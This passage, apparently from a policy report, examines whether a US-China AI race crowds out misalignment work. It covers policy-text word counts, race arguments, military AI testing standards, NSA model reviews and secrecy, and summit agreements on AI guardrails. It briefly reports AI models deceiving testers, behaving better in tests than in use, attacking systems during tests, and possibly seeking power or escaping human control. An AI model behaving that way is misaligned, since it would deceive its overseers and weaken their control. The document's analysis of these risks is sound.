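According to the memo, people outside the United States mostly discussed Washington's power to switch off a model they relied on. They called it a "kill switch", the term CNAS's researchers use for a device to stop a runaway agent. They saw dependence on the Americans as the danger, and the block strengthened the case for their countries to build their own AI. If those countries succeed, more countries will have powerful models, and each will need people who can tell whether its models are safe.

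The block reinforced an existing priority more than it turned a conversation about dangerous AI into one about American power, because misalignment had been getting little attention. According to the memo, rogue agents and other shared catastrophes had not been central to debates about national control of AI. Many of the countries concerned saw them as remote, or less urgent than jobs and access to the technology.

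### Counting words in policy texts

Guo and Zhang measured language across many policy texts and found "safety" near engineering terms in American texts and near "stability" in Chinese ones. In the European texts, which include the EU's AI Act, the word closest to "safety" was "health", which suggests that officials were thinking of AI as they think of medicines or machinery.

The method works by moving a window 15 words wide through each text and noting which words fall inside it together. Common words will often meet by chance, so Guo and Zhang use a score that corrects for this:

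score = ln[*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*))] / −ln *p*(*x*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of windows that contain the first word, *p*(*y*) the share that contain the second, and *p*(*x*, *y*) the share that contain both. The score is 0 if the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they always appear together.

The American result is fragile. "Safety" appears in 280 windows and "robustness" in 15, and they share 14. The published score of 0.38 implies about 2,000 windows in all, so they would share about two by chance. But the many multiples of 15 in the results suggest that the window moves forward one word at a time, which would put a word that occurs once inside 15 windows. "Robustness" and "reliability", the next closest word to "safety", therefore each seem to have occurred only once in the processed American texts. One sentence listing the qualities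 of a good AI system could have produced both results.

The European result is more reliable, since "health" appears in 975 windows and must have occurred at least 65 times. "Stability" occurred at least nine times in the Chinese texts. Guo and Zhang's broader conclusion, that the three governments are regulating different things under the same name, also rests on a measure of which terms connect to other well-connected terms. Procedures for certifying products ranked highest in the European texts, and sectors such as education and employment ranked highest in the American ones.

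Neither "alignment" nor "control" appears among the 20 closest neighbors of "safety" in the American or European texts, or of *anquan* in the Chinese ones. This is limited evidence about whether the texts cover misalignment, because the scores depend on which terms the software was set to recognize as single units, and a text can require companies to prevent loss of control several paragraphs away from the word "safety".

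The study is also a poor test of crowding out. It pools three years of documents, so it cannot show whether attention to misalignment fell after governments began to talk more about security. The American texts include a Biden order that Trump revoked in January 2025, so they mix two administrations with very different views. And as Guo and Zhang acknowledge, policy texts describe what governments intend, which may differ from what officials enforce. Counting words by year would be a start, but it would be more useful to know how many people at each agency worked on misalignment and what work they had to set aside to respond to cyberattacks.

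## Does the idea of a race with China displace safety work?

Much of what defense research institutions write about AI discusses competition with China. Critics say this emphasis weakens regulation, lowers safety standards for military AI, and leads researchers to withhold information that others need. There is a reasonable reply to each criticism. Fear of losing control of AI has also given the American and Chinese governments something to discuss.

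### Race language and regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should delay safety rules until it has a secure lead in AI. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, finds this belief in both Washington and Beijing. Much of the American evidence comes from letters that AI companies sent the government in March 2025, when the White House was preparing its AI Action Plan.

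OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It said state AI laws could make the economy less competitive and undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most capable models. Anthropic wanted officials to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment, but also wanted agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

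The letters suggest the companies expected the argument to work. They don't show that it changed anyone's mind, or that the companies would have welcomed regulation if China had posed no threat. Technology companies made the same argument before today's AI models existed. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

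The race argument has had mixed success in American politics. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that the United States would lose the race to China without it. The ban did not become law, and California adopted SB 53 that autumn. When President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, he said that its requirements threatened "American technological leadership", but he had already promised before taking office to repeal it.

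Abiri mainly argues that delaying regulation fails even as a security policy. Delay would succeed only if a lead in AI lasted, safety rules slowed developers enough to matter, and the benefits of being first outweighed the dangers of rushed deployment.

There is good evidence that American leads over China in AI are short. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Yet the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI, and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Part of that fall may be a ceiling effect, since two models that answer most questions correctly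 can't have very different scores. Measuring the gap in months is more useful, and Britain's AI Security Institute later found recent Chinese models four to seven months behind at cyberattacks.

Abiri is less convincing on whether rules slow developers down. Abiri argues that clear rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards helped produce the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. But carmakers had decades to adapt, and a rule that delayed each release by three months would certainly matter to an AI company with a lead of only a few months. A duty to publish safety plans, like the one in SB 53, would slow the company much less. Because the delay depends on the rule, the race is a poor argument against regulation in general.

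China seems to have made a similar trade-off on a smaller scale. A draft of its 2023 rules for generative AI included a blanket licensing requirement. The final version dropped it but kept security assessments and strict content controls. Abiri infers the motive from public statements and successive drafts because the Chinese government reveals little about its internal debates.

### Could a lead buy time for safety?

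Supporters of a race reply that a country can slow down and make its AI safe only if it is well ahead of its rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*.

If a developer that normally spends a quarter of its time on safety postpones that work for two years, it will have six months of safety work to make up. It can do so without falling behind only if it is at least six months ahead. Chinese models are four to seven months behind, so the lead may or may not be long enough. The one advantage of postponing is that researchers can study the powerful model itself instead of guessing from weaker ones. But the developer could lose its lead before using it for safety work, for example if a spy copies the weights.

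People who make this argument also often confuse a country's lead with a company's. If three American companies are six months ahead of China but only weeks apart from one another, a company that stops for six months will lose customers to the other two long before a Chinese company catches up. The government could require all three to wait together, but people often cite the race as a reason to oppose that kind of regulation.

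Developers have sometimes delayed releasing models while they were ahead. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, used it for safety research before offering it to the public. It released Claude after the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer and more aligned before releasing it in March 2023. But both companies had much less money at stake then than they do now.

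A more recent case concerns misuse. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. The company planned to release Astra widely but to limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. This restriction would make Astra harder for hackers to use, but it has little to do with whether the model's own aims are sound.

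Governments may have done something similar. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally delays them, and that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei does not name the sources for this or explain what was wrong with the models, so the reasons may have had nothing to do with alignment. Still, an administration that often talks about beating China was apparently willing to give up some of the country's lead.

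### Military AI and the meaning of "safety"

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that the supposed arms race with China is lowering safety standards for military AI. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which also objected to the British institute's partnership with a defense laboratory. They say that AI companies and AI safety organizations have taken terms from safety engineering and applied them to weaker practices.

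Khlaaf and Myers West compare today's practices with those of the Cold War. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, studied how much risk the public would accept from a new technology. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of ordinary life. Engineers still set numerical targets. On one common four-level scale, a safety system at the lowest level may fail up to once in every ten times it is needed, and one at the highest no more than once in 10,000. Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should estimate such risks and let others decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies now both estimate the risks and decide which to accept.

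They mainly distinguish harmful intent from system failure. Tests of alignment and dangerous capabilities check whether a model has harmful aims or could help people who do. Safety engineers study the harm a system could cause in a particular setting, even if its purpose is harmless and it goes wrong. For example, the developer of software that identifies missile launchers for an army might test whether it follows instructions and refuses to help terrorists. A safety engineer would want to know how often it mistakes an ambulance for a launcher in dust or darkness, and what happens next. Software that passes the developer's tests could still make that mistake and get the people in the ambulance killed.

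Khlaaf and Myers West see the same problem with safety cases. In older industries, each safety case covers one use in one environment. AI companies have applied the term to much more general claims, such as the claim that a model will not try to undermine its developer's safety measures. They have done so without saying how often it would be acceptable for the model to try.

Khlaaf and Myers West counted talk of alignment among the causes of lower standards, which is nearly the reverse of the worry that a race displaces work on misalignment. They also considered claims about AI systems' intentions speculative, a view that is harder to maintain after models attacked real computer systems during tests in the summer of 2026. Their preferred method, setting a numerical limit on failures, works poorly for a model that behaves better in tests than in use.

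They have better evidence that companies changed the vocabulary than that the Pentagon lowered its standards. Their main military example is Task Force Lima, which the Defense Department created to work out how to evaluate models like those behind chatbots. The task force relied on broad tests of ability and ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". This doesn't show that the military put a system into service after it failed an older standard, although it does sound hasty.

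Armed forces can also test more strictly than companies do. The Pentagon's system safety standard requires designers to eliminate hazards where they can and reduce the rest, and sets thresholds for acceptable risk. Walske's 1968 limit on accidental nuclear detonations was far more precise than anything in the AI companies' safety frameworks. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves cite a warning from Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, the Navy's chief information officer, that commercial AI models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and are not recommended for operations. If VandeHei is right, the government has also held back models that their developers presumably wanted to release.

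Competition can even encourage strict testing, as the National Security Commission on AI argued, because an army facing a capable enemy needs weapons that work. But strict rules need people to enforce them, and in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office by about half.

### Secrecy and the cryptography findings

Alignment researchers depend on one another's results. If a company discovers that a training method teaches models to deceive people, other companies that use the method need to know, and outsiders need enough detail to check the finding. Security agencies sometimes have good reasons to limit publication, as a cryptography case from December 2026 illustrates.

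In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack threatened systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought the timing was ideal because the world was moving to new forms of encryption, and published attacks could show which of them could be trusted.

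According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google then told the government that they had made much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a New York Times article reporting that the NSA then asked the two companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed the request at that point. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies paused, and that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work.

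On December 5 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They did not announce a pause. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

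The companies might have withheld the details even if the NSA had said nothing. Withholding them was probably right, because a method for breaking encryption is close to a weapon, and people can switch to newer encryption without knowing how the attack works. Most alignment findings differ in both respects. A thief gains little from knowing that a model hides its aims, while other developers may need the details to fix the same fault in their own models. Exceptions include research on how to remove a model's safeguards.

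The NSA's secret model reviews are more worrying for alignment than its request about cryptography. If its experts found that a model deceived its testers, outside researchers might never hear of it, including developers who had trained their own models the same way. VandeHei approves of the agency's involvement but finds it unclear why the administration keeps the reviews hidden. Khlaaf and Myers West say that outsiders trying to check military AI face both corporate secrecy and military classification. Government security bodies can still share some of their work. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, publishes tests and funds outside alignment research.

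### A danger both countries share

Losing control of a powerful AI system could harm both China and the United States, whichever country built it. In the race game with accidents, even a selfish government had reason to share convincing evidence of the danger with its rival.

Before President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) supported putting AI on the agenda, mainly because people could misuse a powerful American or Chinese model to cause a catastrophe. Trump told reporters that he and Xi Jinping had discussed "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*, but they signed nothing on AI. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that they agreed to restart an official dialogue on AI. The two governments had held no official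 AI talks since 2024, when they declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. The agreement raised hopes of a consensus on dangers including biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and AI models "going rogue". A new Board of Trade appeared to exclude AI and advanced chips from its work, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

Scientists had already gone further in unofficial talks. Leading Chinese and Western researchers have met since 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Such meetings can agree on stronger language partly because the participants can't commit any government to it.

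Some official Chinese descriptions of the risk resemble Western ones. In September 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee warned in a framework that AI might someday acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. Fudan University (2026), in an article on the May meeting, placed AI within a broader effort to keep relations between the two countries stable and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

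Other Chinese concerns have more to do with American power. One expert in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes a worry in Beijing that American companies will build powerful cyber tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. This gives China a reason to support shared practices on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication. But the expert expects China to develop and deploy AI agents faster while it writes rules for them, because China also sees agents as a chance to leap ahead.

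The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that by September, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' next meeting. Eighteen months after OpenAI's letter about the Chinese Communist Party, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that the United States and China should not risk losing control of AI in their race to dominate it. He thought an agreement could fit on one page.

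The official talks were slower. American officials had wanted a separate round on AI before Xi came to Washington on September 24, but after many delays AI became part of wider trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. At the summit, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control" and Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His stated reason is unusually direct evidence that the race can displace a safety measure.

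Even so, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to "minimum guardrails" for AI in Shenzhen on November 19. They also discussed superintelligence, but not in enough detail to define it. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened limits on chip exports to China.

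Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handled much of the negotiating, had said before the trip that he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That could help with misalignment, since a good way to catch deceptive models would benefit both countries without threatening either. Bessent said afterward that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Danzig had questioned this kind of protection in 2018.

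The incident channel addresses the risk that one side mistakes an accident for an attack, which The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) listed as an unsolved problem before the September summit. All the groups in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a private channel to China set up before a crisis. Using the channel would take some trust, since a warning might reveal how capable a country's newest models are. Officials would also need to know about the incident, and as with Claude's false tip to the police, they may hear of it only after the company has noticed.
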